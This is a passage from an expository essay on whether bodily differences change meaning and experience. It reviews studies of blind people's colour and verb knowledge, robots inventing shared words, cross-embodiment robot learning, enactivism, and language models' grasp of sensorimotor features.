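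The result does support the claim that small changes in the body matter. Left- and right-handers have nearly the same body but evaluate the space around them slightly differently. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* goes further, taking Casasanto's experiments as evidence that abstract concepts must have some tie to sensing and moving. But the task depends on left- and right-handers understanding "good" in the same way. Both groups knew which animal was the good one and differed only over where to put it. They seem to differ in what they associate with goodness, not in what they mean by the word.

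### Colour words without colour

Blindness allows a harder test of shared meaning, because some words refer to things that a blind person cannot perceive at all. John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought that a blind person who had learned to call marigolds yellow might suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture. In the early twentieth century, educational psychologists called blind people's use of such words "verbalisms", because they assumed the words had no meaning for the people using them.

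Psychologists can test part of this by asking people how similar two colours are, giving only the names. A computer program then maps the names so that similar colours lie close together. Sighted people's answers produce a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and violet back to red. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, compared 16 students born totally blind, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15 and 16 who could see. All three groups' answers produced the circle. Saysani's thesis, *How the Blind “See” Colour*, found roughly the same circle in people born blind. They also arranged less basic colour terms sensibly and had learned many colour associations.

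Individuals vary a good deal around these averages, however. Some people born blind reproduce the colour circle, while others give answers far from it. So language can teach a person how colours are related, but less reliably than sight does.

Saysani also tested people with severe red-green colour blindness. When they compared coloured cards, the red-green dimension of their map collapsed. It reappeared when the cards had the colour names printed on them, so they could make the distinction from words even though they could not make it by sight. When they judged the names alone, their map did not differ reliably from that of people with normal colour vision.

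Emotional associations seem to pass between different eyes as well. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021), 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men matched 12 colours with 20 emotions. For colour words, the two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.82. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

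### Peeking, staring and glowing

Blind children learn words like "look" and "see" early. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who held out her hands when someone told her to look. When they asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put it in her pocket. She also knew that sighted people could see colours and that she could not.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, examined how detailed this knowledge is in adults. Twenty-five people blind from birth and 22 sighted people rated the similarity of 2,041 pairs of verbs on a seven-point scale, which took each of them six to eight hours over several weeks. The list included verbs for ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and for ways of giving off light, such as "glow" and "sparkle". Another 266 sighted people rated part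 of the list online to provide a standard of comparison. If blindness changes what these verbs mean to people, the blind group's ratings should have matched the online ratings less closely than those of the 22 sighted people did.

The blind and sighted participants' judgments agreed about equally well with the online group's. For verbs of looking, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted, and for verbs of light it was 0.93 and 0.91. Blind people separated long, intense looks (staring and gawking) from brief looks (peeking and glancing), and steady lights from flickering ones. They did not treat "look" as a general word for finding out, or as a kind of touching. Kelli took "look" to mean exploring with her hands when the instruction was for her, but the blind adults, who judged the verbs without being told who was looking, took it to imply a sighted person.

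The two groups did differ slightly over verbs of touch and sound, on which the blind participants agreed with one another more than the sighted participants did. Bedny and colleagues doubt that sharper senses explain this. They suggest that blind people talk about touch and sound more often, so the difference would come from conversation and not directly from perception.

Bedny and colleagues argue that the blind participants knew more than which words tend to occur together. They point out that similarity ratings predict how people perform on other tasks, such as sorting things into categories, and that blind people can also define these verbs and use them sensibly. One blind woman explained that you could sit on a rocking chair and "not notice the color of it at all". This is about as much evidence as we could ask for that a speaker understands a word.

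Verbs may be easier than colours because many of the differences between them have counterparts in other senses. A stare lasts longer than a glance, and a touch can also be long or short. A blaze is stronger than a glow, and a sound can also be strong or weak. The difference between red and orange has no counterpart in hearing or touch.

### Elephants with fur

Knowing how colours relate to one another is different from knowing which things have them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, separately by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that the groups had in common, about two-thirds for shape and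 an eighth for colour.

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though colour was the easiest feature to describe. Sighted people described their colour piles briefly and in much the same words ("white", "black and white"), while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people learned about appearance from what sighted people say, and so missed whatever is hard to put into words.

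Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. For example, they infer that a pigeon has feathers and wings because it is a bird. Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Almost all the sighted participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have bare skin, but 30 per cent of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, and 50 per cent said that hippos do, as one would expect of land mammals. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted participants picked the parrot and most blind participants picked the giraffe. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

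People can't reliably infer an animal's colour this way because colour is only loosely related to kind. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Locke's explanation remains possible. People born blind can't connect the word "white" with a remembered colour, as sighted people can, so they may find it harder to remember that polar bears are white. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with sight, though, since individual blind participants also differed from sighted ones when they sorted animals by diet.

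Inference works better for things that people make. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various objects have. Both groups guessed more colours for a book of fairy tales than for an instruction manual. Ratings of how useful colour is to each object predicted the guesses of blind and sighted people almost equally well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. But their reasons differed, with a sighted person saying that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful and a blind person saying that colours get a child's attention.

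Blind people who know an object's colour may make less use of it than sighted people do. In a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they did not rely on colour when they judged which ones were alike. For example, a blind person may know that lemons and bananas are both yellow but not group them together for that reason, as a sighted person might.

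### What language leaves out

Brain scans suggest that knowledge of colour takes a different form in people who have never seen. Ella Striem-Amit, Caramazza and colleagues scanned people while they listened to words for things anyone can perceive, such as "cup", things only sighted people can perceive, such as "rainbow", and abstract words. BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who’ve never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) reports that the brains of people born blind responded to colour words more as they did to abstract ones. Caramazza's explanation is that blind people know what "red" means "in the same way that you know what justice means".

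In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues argued that knowledge of colour is coded in two ways, one derived from the senses, which only sighted people have, and one derived from language and reasoning, which blind and sighted people share. If they are right, a sighted person knows that roses are red in the way a blind person does, and also through the sensory code.

That extra knowledge seems to matter most for living things. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how alike two birds are than about how alike two places are. Even so, the blind participants' brains responded distinctively to living things, much as sighted people's do. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people mimed animals less often than sighted people did and listed fewer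 of the animals' perceptible features, but they were just as likely to mime things that one can hold.

Many of these gaps are ordinary ignorance, and a sentence could fill them. Someone who thinks that elephants have fur means the same animal by "elephant" as everyone else, and only needs to be told that its skin is bare. Sighted people have similar gaps, since few of them know that sharks have scales. Although blindness is a large difference, blind people learn a great deal about vision through language, including the structure of the colour circle and the difference between a glimpse and a gaze. Since people who have never seen agree with the sighted about so much, it would be surprising if two sighted people meant different things by "near" because their eyes were spaced 3 mm differently, or by "red" because their cone pigments differed by one amino acid.

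No sentence will tell a blind person how red looks. The people born without colour vision who were interviewed for *Non-visual colour* had opinions about colours and even had favourites, but colour remained abstract to them and mattered little in their private lives. Sighted people cannot put the look of a colour into words either. In a passage that Bedny and colleagues quote, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman observed in 1970 that we easily report that orange is more like red than like blue, but can say nothing significant about the experience of orange itself.

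## Robots with different bodies

People born without hands or sight mean much the same by their words as everyone else, but researchers cannot give them different bodies to test the effect. With a robot, researchers can swap the gripper, move the camera or run the same program on a different arm, and they can inspect the program's internal values while it runs. These experiments can show whether robots with different bodies share a skill, such as picking up a cup, and whether they use a word for the same things. It is much harder to find out whether they share an experience, because nobody knows whether any robot has experiences.

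### Inventing words together

In the 1990s Luc Steels, a Belgian researcher in artificial intelligence, began to study how machines could build up their own vocabulary. He used language games, short exchanges in which a speaker uses a word to pick out an object and both players then adjust according to whether it worked. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a public version that opened at an exhibition in Antwerp in 1999. The players were software agents that looked through movable cameras at geometric figures on a white board. People could log in over the internet to teach the agents words or play using words the agents had made up.

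In 2005, Steels and Belpaeme, in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, used the same kind of game to study colour. They simulated groups of ten agents that started with no colour categories and no words. The agents "saw" 1,269 standard colour chips, each as three numbers for lightness, red-green and yellow-blue. A category was a region of this colour space around one or more typical colours. One round went like this:

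1. A speaker and a hearer receive the same four chips. Only the speaker knows which chip is the topic.
2. The speaker looks for a category that applies to the topic and to none of the other three chips. If it has none, the round fails.
3. The speaker utters the word that it links most strongly with that category. If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables.
4. The hearer finds the category that it links most strongly with the word and points to the chip that fits best. If the word is new to the hearer, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer links the word to a category that singles out that chip.
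5. If the hearer pointed to the right chip, both agents strengthen the link they used and weaken its rivals. If not, they weaken the link, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adjusts its category.

Each link has a strength between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 and changes by 0.1 at a time. An agent is more likely to reuse a word that has worked, so popular words replace the alternatives. The agents came to understand each other in up to 90 per cent of rounds.

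Steels and Belpaeme also measured how far apart the agents' sets of categories were, on a scale where 0 means identical. Agents that practised telling chips apart without talking were 9 to 10 units apart on average within a group and 10 to 11 units apart between groups. When they played the guessing game, the distance within a group fell to between 0.3 and 0.6. Talking brought their categories close together, and the small differences that remained did not stop the agents from understanding each other.

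The colour categories of groups that never met stayed between 3.8 and 6.1 units apart, although every agent had the same simulated colour vision and learned from the same set of chips. Two agents can therefore divide up colours differently even when their bodies are identical. Steels and Belpaeme remark that no two cameras leave the factory quite alike, but they did not build such differences into their agents, so the study could not show what a difference in bodies would have added.

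In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson objected that real communities are never so uniform. Colour-blind people use the majority's colour words, more or less effectively, for distinctions they cannot see. In one society, many people see no colour at all but still share a practical colour vocabulary with their neighbours. Jameson thought that even minor differences in perception could change how quickly the agents agreed and how stable their categories were.

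### Different sensors, the same word

Later researchers gave the agents different sensors. In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (2024), Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues had groups of agents play a similar game about objects in pictures, wines and credit card transactions. Each wine came with 11 measurements, such as acidity, residual sugar and alcohol, and the researchers could choose which of these each agent could sense. For every word, an agent stored a typical value on each of its own sensors, how much that value varied, and how much that sensor mattered to the word. Agents never had access to each other's readings.

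Botoko Ekila and colleagues report that groups of agents with different, badly calibrated or broken sensors could still develop a working shared vocabulary. They conclude that agents can share a word while its meaning stays tied to each agent's own sensors.

Suppose one agent can sense alcohol but not sugar, and another can sense sugar but not alcohol. If the strong wines in a collection are also the dry ones, both agents can use the same word for the same bottles, one judging by alcohol and the other by sugar. They would disagree about a strong, sweet wine. Steels and Belpaeme describe a similar case, in which a word means "bright" to some agents and "yellow" to others for as long as the brightest object in view is usually also the yellow one. When a bright blue object appears, the group has to choose between the two meanings. Agents that can sense both properties can settle on either, but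 an agent with no sensor for alcohol can only find out that the word sometimes doesn't work.

A bodily difference may limit how closely two agents can agree, and the limit may go unnoticed until they encounter an unusual object. Whether this kind of agreement is enough for shared meaning depends as much on what meaning is as on the robots.

Using words in the same way is not enough for shared experience. Boris Kotchoubey, commenting on the colour study, wrote that Steels and Belpaeme had explained why people use similar words in a similar way, but that the interesting question for psychologists is how similar words can stand for similar experience. In *Language and the game of life*, Harnad (2005) objected that language is more than naming. He thinks it evolved because it lets people acquire new categories by being told about them, as blind adults have learned the difference between a glow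 and a sparkle. The agents in these games learn a word only when the thing it names is in front of them, so agents with different senses could probably come to share more than the games suggest.

### One network for many bodies

The agents in language games build their categories from nothing, each with its own sensors. Many roboticists now instead train one control system on recordings from many different bodies, an approach called cross-embodiment learning. Sudeep Dasari and colleagues did this in 2019 with a dataset called RoboNet, and in 2023 a large group of laboratories put together a bigger one, Open X-Embodiment, which covers a few dozen types of robot.

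The control system is usually a neural network already trained on images and text. It takes in camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the next stretch of movement. Training adjusts the network until its output matches the robot's recorded movements, which a human operator usually controlled.

Researchers can easily put pictures into a common form by shrinking them all to the same size. Movements are harder, because one arm may have six joints and another seven, so a list of joint angles for one makes no sense for the other. Some researchers pad all the lists to the same length, and others give each type of robot its own output module on top of a shared network. Another common solution is to describe only how the gripper moves through space and let each robot's own software work out how to bend its joints. In 2024 Ria Doshi and colleagues used a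 single network for handling objects, navigating, walking and flying.

### A different gripper

These networks can be very sensitive to small changes in the body. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) report in *LAP* that such networks rarely work on a new robot without further training, even when only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera differs. The researchers tested five publicly available networks on three robots that were new to the networks, including a Franka arm with an unfamiliar gripper and camera position. The best network did well on the Franka set-up it had trained on, but all five failed completely on the new robots.

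This looks like good evidence that small changes in the body matter, at least for skill, but their effect also seems to depend on how movement is described. Zha and colleagues trained a network of their own to predict short phrases such as "move forward 5 cm" or "tilt forward 45 degrees", which a program worked out from the recordings. A small module attached to the network turned what it had learned into smooth movement. Without any further training, the network succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the three new robots. A network with the same design and recordings, but with a numerical code for movement, had only about half as many successes.

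Both networks faced the same change of body, so much of the fragility must have come from how they had learned to describe movement. "Move forward 5 cm" applies to any gripper, just as reaching for whatever the eyes are looking at works for long and short arms. The test was fairly narrow, though, because all the robots had a single arm and each network had 20 attempts at each of two tasks per robot, such as putting a towel in a basket or pouring something out of a bowl.

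The networks were also at a disadvantage compared with people who change their glasses, because they could not learn while they worked. But a network can adapt to a changed body with practice, as the people who wore inverting goggles did. When Zha and colleagues gave their network 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack with one of the new arms, it got about halfway through the task on average. Other networks needed about two and a half times as many demonstrations to do as well.

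### Learning from human hands

A human hand differs from a gripper far more than one gripper differs from another. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could still learn from people. They recorded 14 hours of household tasks done by people wearing a camera on the head and, in most versions, one on each wrist. Software located 17 points on each hand, and the researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a position and direction, as if the hand were a gripper. They did not estimate from the video how far a hand was open, so the network had to learn when to close its gripper from robot recordings alone.

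In each task, the human recordings showed something that the robot recordings did not. The table gives success rates for the first two tasks and, for the other two, scores based on how many things the robot put in the right place.

| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot recordings only | Human recordings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
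| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is the most impressive. The robot learned to sort eggs by colour entirely from recordings of people. The robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, and without the human recordings the robot placed them more or less at random.

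However, the human recordings helped only if the network had already trained on a wide variety of robot recordings. They did not help a network that had trained on none of these, or on only a quarter of the full variety. Kareer and colleagues also tested about seven and a half hours of recordings from another make of robot arm. These improved the score for clearing a table, as the human recordings did, but recordings from the robot itself helped more than either. The network seems to learn from recordings of people much as it learns from recordings of another type of robot.

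Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, measured which parts of a movement transfer from people to robots. They kept the robot recordings the same and varied the amount of human video from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of about 1,850 hours. Their common form was more detailed than the one Kareer and colleagues used, with 108 numbers for every moment to describe the position and orientation of each wrist and each of the ten fingertips.

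With more human video, the networks' errors in predicting where a robot's wrist would go were 10 to 20 per cent smaller. Their predictions of how the wrist would turn and where the fingertips would be did not improve consistently. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because software that tracks hands in video makes small errors, which matter little for a long reach but can obscure a slight turn of a finger. They also suggest that human and robot hands may need different adjustments to keep hold of an object once a finger touches it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and only the second concerns the body.

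The gains in task performance were modest. Yuan and colleagues trained two kinds of network, and after further training each made 240 attempts at tasks in simulated kitchens. With all the human video instead of 1 per cent of it, success rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for one kind and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for the other. Each gain amounts to 13 or 14 extra successes and could be chance on its own, but both kinds of network improved.

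### Whether the bodies converge inside the network

Researchers can also compare the patterns of numbers that human and robot recordings produce inside a network. Kareer and colleagues plotted these patterns as points on a flat map. In networks without varied training, human and robot points formed separate clusters. As the variety of robot recordings grew, the clusters began to overlap and transfer improved. In the network that Zha and colleagues trained on phrases, points from the new robots overlapped with points from familiar ones much more than in the network that used a numerical code. These maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they can exaggerate or hide a gap between groups.

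Yuan and colleagues used a more exact measure, the distance between the average human pattern and the average robot pattern divided by how much the patterns varied within each group. In networks that predicted only movements, this figure fell as the amount of human video increased. It did not fall consistently in networks that also had to predict a video of what would happen next. Yuan and colleagues think a network that predicts video must represent what the hand looks like, while one that predicts only movements can leave this out.

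If they are right, how similarly a network represents two bodies depends on what the network has to produce, as well as on the bodies. Clark similarly suggests that using vision for planning and action may filter out low-level detail. The video-predicting networks also placed the wrist more accurately as the human recordings increased, and they generally made smaller errors than the other networks. So a network can transfer a skill from one body to another while still representing the two bodies quite differently.

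Even a complete overlap would be weak evidence about experience, because it would mean only that the network responds to a human hand and a gripper in the same way when it selects a movement. A functionalist might count that as a reason to think that two robots running the network would be in similar mental states, if they had any. Enactivists have several reasons to disagree.

### What enactivists accept and deny

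Enactivists have generally welcomed robots that use their bodies and surroundings instead of a detailed inner model. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, argues that such robots did more to make embodied views of the mind respectable than philosophical argument could. But he denies that any existing robot is autonomous in the enactive sense, because none produces and maintains itself. The researcher decides which part of the set-up counts as the agent. Froese cites Di Paolo, who writes that a closed loop between sensing and moving "does not fully solve the problem of meaning in AI". A network that uses camera images of an arm to control it has this kind of loop.

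Froese also cites the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, who thought a machine would need "a model of a body very much like ours" for things to matter to it as they do to us. Like Noë, Dreyfus does not say exactly how similar the body would have to be.

Froese thinks researchers can learn about autonomy from robots without first creating life. He suggests starting with machines in which some internal process has to sustain itself and affects how the machine behaves. Researchers had already used self-regulating mechanisms to study how a robot copes when its senses are inverted.

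Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar assessment of reinforcement learning, a method Sutton helped to found. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which behaviour brings the most reward over time. They find two important similarities with enactivism. The agent gathers its own experience by acting, and it evaluates its behaviour as it goes along. A thermostat registers only how far the room currently is from the target temperature, whereas a reinforcement learner can take into account the much later effects of its actions.

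Rafiee and Sutton also find three differences from enactivism. A designer chooses the reward, so the standard of success does not come from the agent's need to keep itself going. Most systems still process what they perceive before choosing an action, while enactivists consider perception and action inseparable. Designers also usually treat the body as an implementation detail, while enactivists think it determines what the agent can perceive. Rafiee and Sutton say explicitly that the resemblance does not make the two theories equivalent.

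The networks that learn from recordings are further from enactivism than reinforcement learning is, because they do not act during training. They are a little like the kitten in the gondola, except that they can learn to sort eggs. One reason may be that the recordings also include the movements that produced each change in the picture. For this kind of skill, an agent does not seem to have to make the movements itself, as long as it learns which movement went with which change.

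A sensorimotor enactivist could answer that the network has acquired a skill without perceiving anything, like the missile guidance system that Degenaar and O'Regan describe. The egg-sorting robot can use its skill in more situations than the missile can, but falls well short of O'Regan's standard for full consciousness. If a future robot met that standard, it would make sense to ask whether a different gripper gave it a different experience. Enactivists who require autonomy would say that even that robot had no world of its own unless it also had to keep itself in existence.

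Rafiee and Sutton suggest that, for a machine, keeping itself in existence could mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. If it means maintaining the battery and motors, different things could be good or bad for two robots with different motors, even if one network controlled both. If it means maintaining learned skills, much the same things could be good or bad for robots with quite different bodies.

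## Language models without bodies

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Unlike robots, which have cameras and grippers, it has no sense organs or limbs. If what an agent can know depends on its body, the effect should be largest in language models.

At the end of 2026, the strongest language models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most of the leading models accept images as well as text. When such a model makes a mistake about bodies, a general lack of ability is no longer a good explanation. Many well-known failures come from models that have since been replaced.

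### Rating words by sense and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 contributors, and covered 18 questions. Seven questions did not mention the senses or movement, and asked, for example, how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is or how easy it is to picture. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five asked how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body. For "flower", for example, people rated how much they experience flowers through smell and through actions of the torso.

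Xu and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When asked how much they experienced a word by sensing or moving, the models consistently answered that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it that way.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. People disagree with one another more on some questions than on others, so the researchers also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no sign that GPT-4 did so on any of the seven non-sensorimotor questions, on four of the six senses or on two of the five body parts. The other three models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on every sense and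 every body part.

A third measure compared how words relate to one another. Pasta is more like noodles than like roses, for example, and the distance between two words' lists of ratings reflects this. Xu and colleagues calculated these distances for each model and each person, then correlated the models' distances with the people's. The correlations for the OpenAI models averaged about 0.41 for the non-sensorimotor ratings and 0.39 for the senses, but only 0.19 for movement. For the Google models, they averaged about 0.31 for the non-sensorimotor ratings, but only 0.08 each for the senses and movement.

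Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is hard for language models. People may seldom write about it, or knowledge of it may depend more on having moved. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would make a body essential.

They also compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were not. The image-trained models improved most on questions whose human ratings correlate with vision, including touch and how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of a question's link with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's over PaLM. This fits the idea that partial access to the senses helps, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides image training. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so a model can reach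 that level without images.

### Newer models

The GPT and Gemini versions in that study date from 2023. The best evidence about more recent ones comes from *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste or smell, emotion and the person's own movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models came closer to people's ratings than smaller ones. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also reports this pattern for ratings of the senses. The gap between models and people therefore seems to have narrowed on direct questions. But only one of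 the 14 scales concerned movement, so the average does not show whether the gap has closed where Xu and colleagues found the models weakest. In two small models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined more closely, ratings of the senses were still far below the human level.

The models matched people less closely in the other experiments. They were given abstract nouns and listed whatever properties or situations came to mind, as people had done in earlier studies. A person thinking of "art" might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers for 293 nouns into four kinds: sensing and moving, inner states and emotions, social matters, and associations between words. They checked whether the models gave each kind of answer for the same nouns as people did. The highest average correlation between a model and people was 0.38, while two groups of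 people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with other words, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. The models mentioned feelings much less often than people did and word associations more often, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The figure of 0.97 compares the averages of two groups, so it is higher than one should expect from a single respondent. Still, the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so they seem to share a way of answering that differs from people's. Models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant were moderately closer to people, so that training explains part of the difference. An assistant may list synonyms where a person would mention a feeling, even if it could say which feeling people associate with the word. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both kinds of test, the models reached 78 per cent of the human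 level when they gave ratings and 32 per cent when they listed properties freely.

### Colour and pitch from text

Some knowledge about the senses can clearly come from text. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of two colours, sounds or tastes from 0 to 1. The models received only written labels, such as the codes web designers use for colours, and three example ratings from people.

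The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, since two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.46. When the researchers mapped GPT-4's answers so that similar colours lay close together, they got the colour circle, as psychologists do with the answers of many people born blind. The map for pitch was a spiral, because the models, like Western listeners, rated notes an octave apart as especially similar.

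This does not show that the models worked out the structure of hearing from ordinary conversation, because their training text must have included a great deal about music and colour. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by referring to octaves and ratios. Marjieh and colleagues present their figures as a lower bound on how much can be learned about perception from language. The models are now old, but a newer model could only raise that bound.

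The study also casts doubt on the value of images for this purpose. GPT-4's lead over the average of the two older models was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. If images had produced the lead, it should have been largest for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute it to richer training on text.

Their results are compatible with the weak ratings Xu and colleagues found for the senses. Similarity ratings depend on how colours relate to other colours, or notes to other notes, which writers have described in detail. Xu and colleagues' ratings depend on how much people use their eyes, hands or torsos when dealing with a thing, which hardly anyone writes down.

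In another test, GPT-4 chose names for 330 colours in English and in Russian. Russian speakers use different basic words for dark and light blue, and so did GPT-4 when asked in Russian. The language alone changed its answers to the same colour codes.

### Models of pictures and models of text

Other researchers have studied the models' internal representations instead of asking the models questions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same internal representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are two sets of shadows, and a good enough model of either would have to recover the things that cast them.

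Their argument starts from what tends to occur together. Many training methods lead a network to treat two things, *a* and *b*, as similar to the degree that they turn up together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(*a*, *b*) ≈ log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*))] + a constant

Suppose that surfboards appear in one scene in 100 and big waves in one in 50. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one scene in 5,000. If they actually appear together in one in 200, the ratio inside the brackets is 25. Counting descriptions of the scenes would give the same ratio as counting photographs, provided that each description mentioned everything in its photograph. A network trained on the photographs and one trained on the descriptions would then learn the same similarities.

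Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this condition rarely holds. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and a photograph cannot easily convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Much the same limit applied to the agents that judged wines by different sensors.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten items matched. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.1 matches, so the agreement is well above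 chance but far from complete.

Several studies have since tested how much of this holds under better measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can look alike by chance. Some similarity arises simply because a network represents each example with thousands of numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all the layers of two networks, and bigger networks have more layers, so a close match is more likely. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

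After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement showed little convergence. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. As language models improve, they seem to agree more with vision models about which things are close to one another, but not about how close they are.

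Vision and language models may agree only roughly even about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of examples from 1,024 to millions. The models' agreement about each item's few nearest neighbours then dropped, while their agreement about the nearest 1 per cent of items held steady. Agreement between two models trained on the same kind of data did not drop.

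*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer language models have continued the trend toward agreement with vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models still agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do. The size of this gap is uncertain, because a language model may represent two captions of the same scene differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that correcting for this changes which models seem closest to vision.

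O'Regan and Noë said that how similar two perceivers are depends on how finely one compares them, and the same appears to be true of these networks. One was trained only on pictures and the other only on words, yet they group things in roughly the same way and differ in the details. This similarity does not settle what a network's inner states are about, an objection that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises against the hypothesis.

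### Recognising a moving body

Some tests of bodily knowledge use moving-dot displays like those Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed to people born without typical arms. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, made 228 such clips from recordings of real movements, 158 of one person (dancing or mopping a floor, for example) and 70 of people interacting. Six models that accept images, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had to choose the right description for each clip from three options.

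The models averaged 38 per cent on clips of one person and 35 per cent on clips of interactions. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people scored about 93 per cent. The human figure comes from only two people, though, and the models received just eight consecutive frames from each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information.

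They nevertheless connect the failure to the models' lack of a body, arguing that people understand actions through their own experience of moving. Vannuscorps and Caramazza's participants with legs had never made the arm movements they were shown either, but they typically recognised half of the actions without any options to choose from, far better than the models did with three options. These participants did have other limbs and a lifetime of watching people move, so a model's trouble with dots may come from how it processes video rather than from having no arms.

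Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* that more than 90 per cent of 53 models failed to produce even a basic human figure out of dots.

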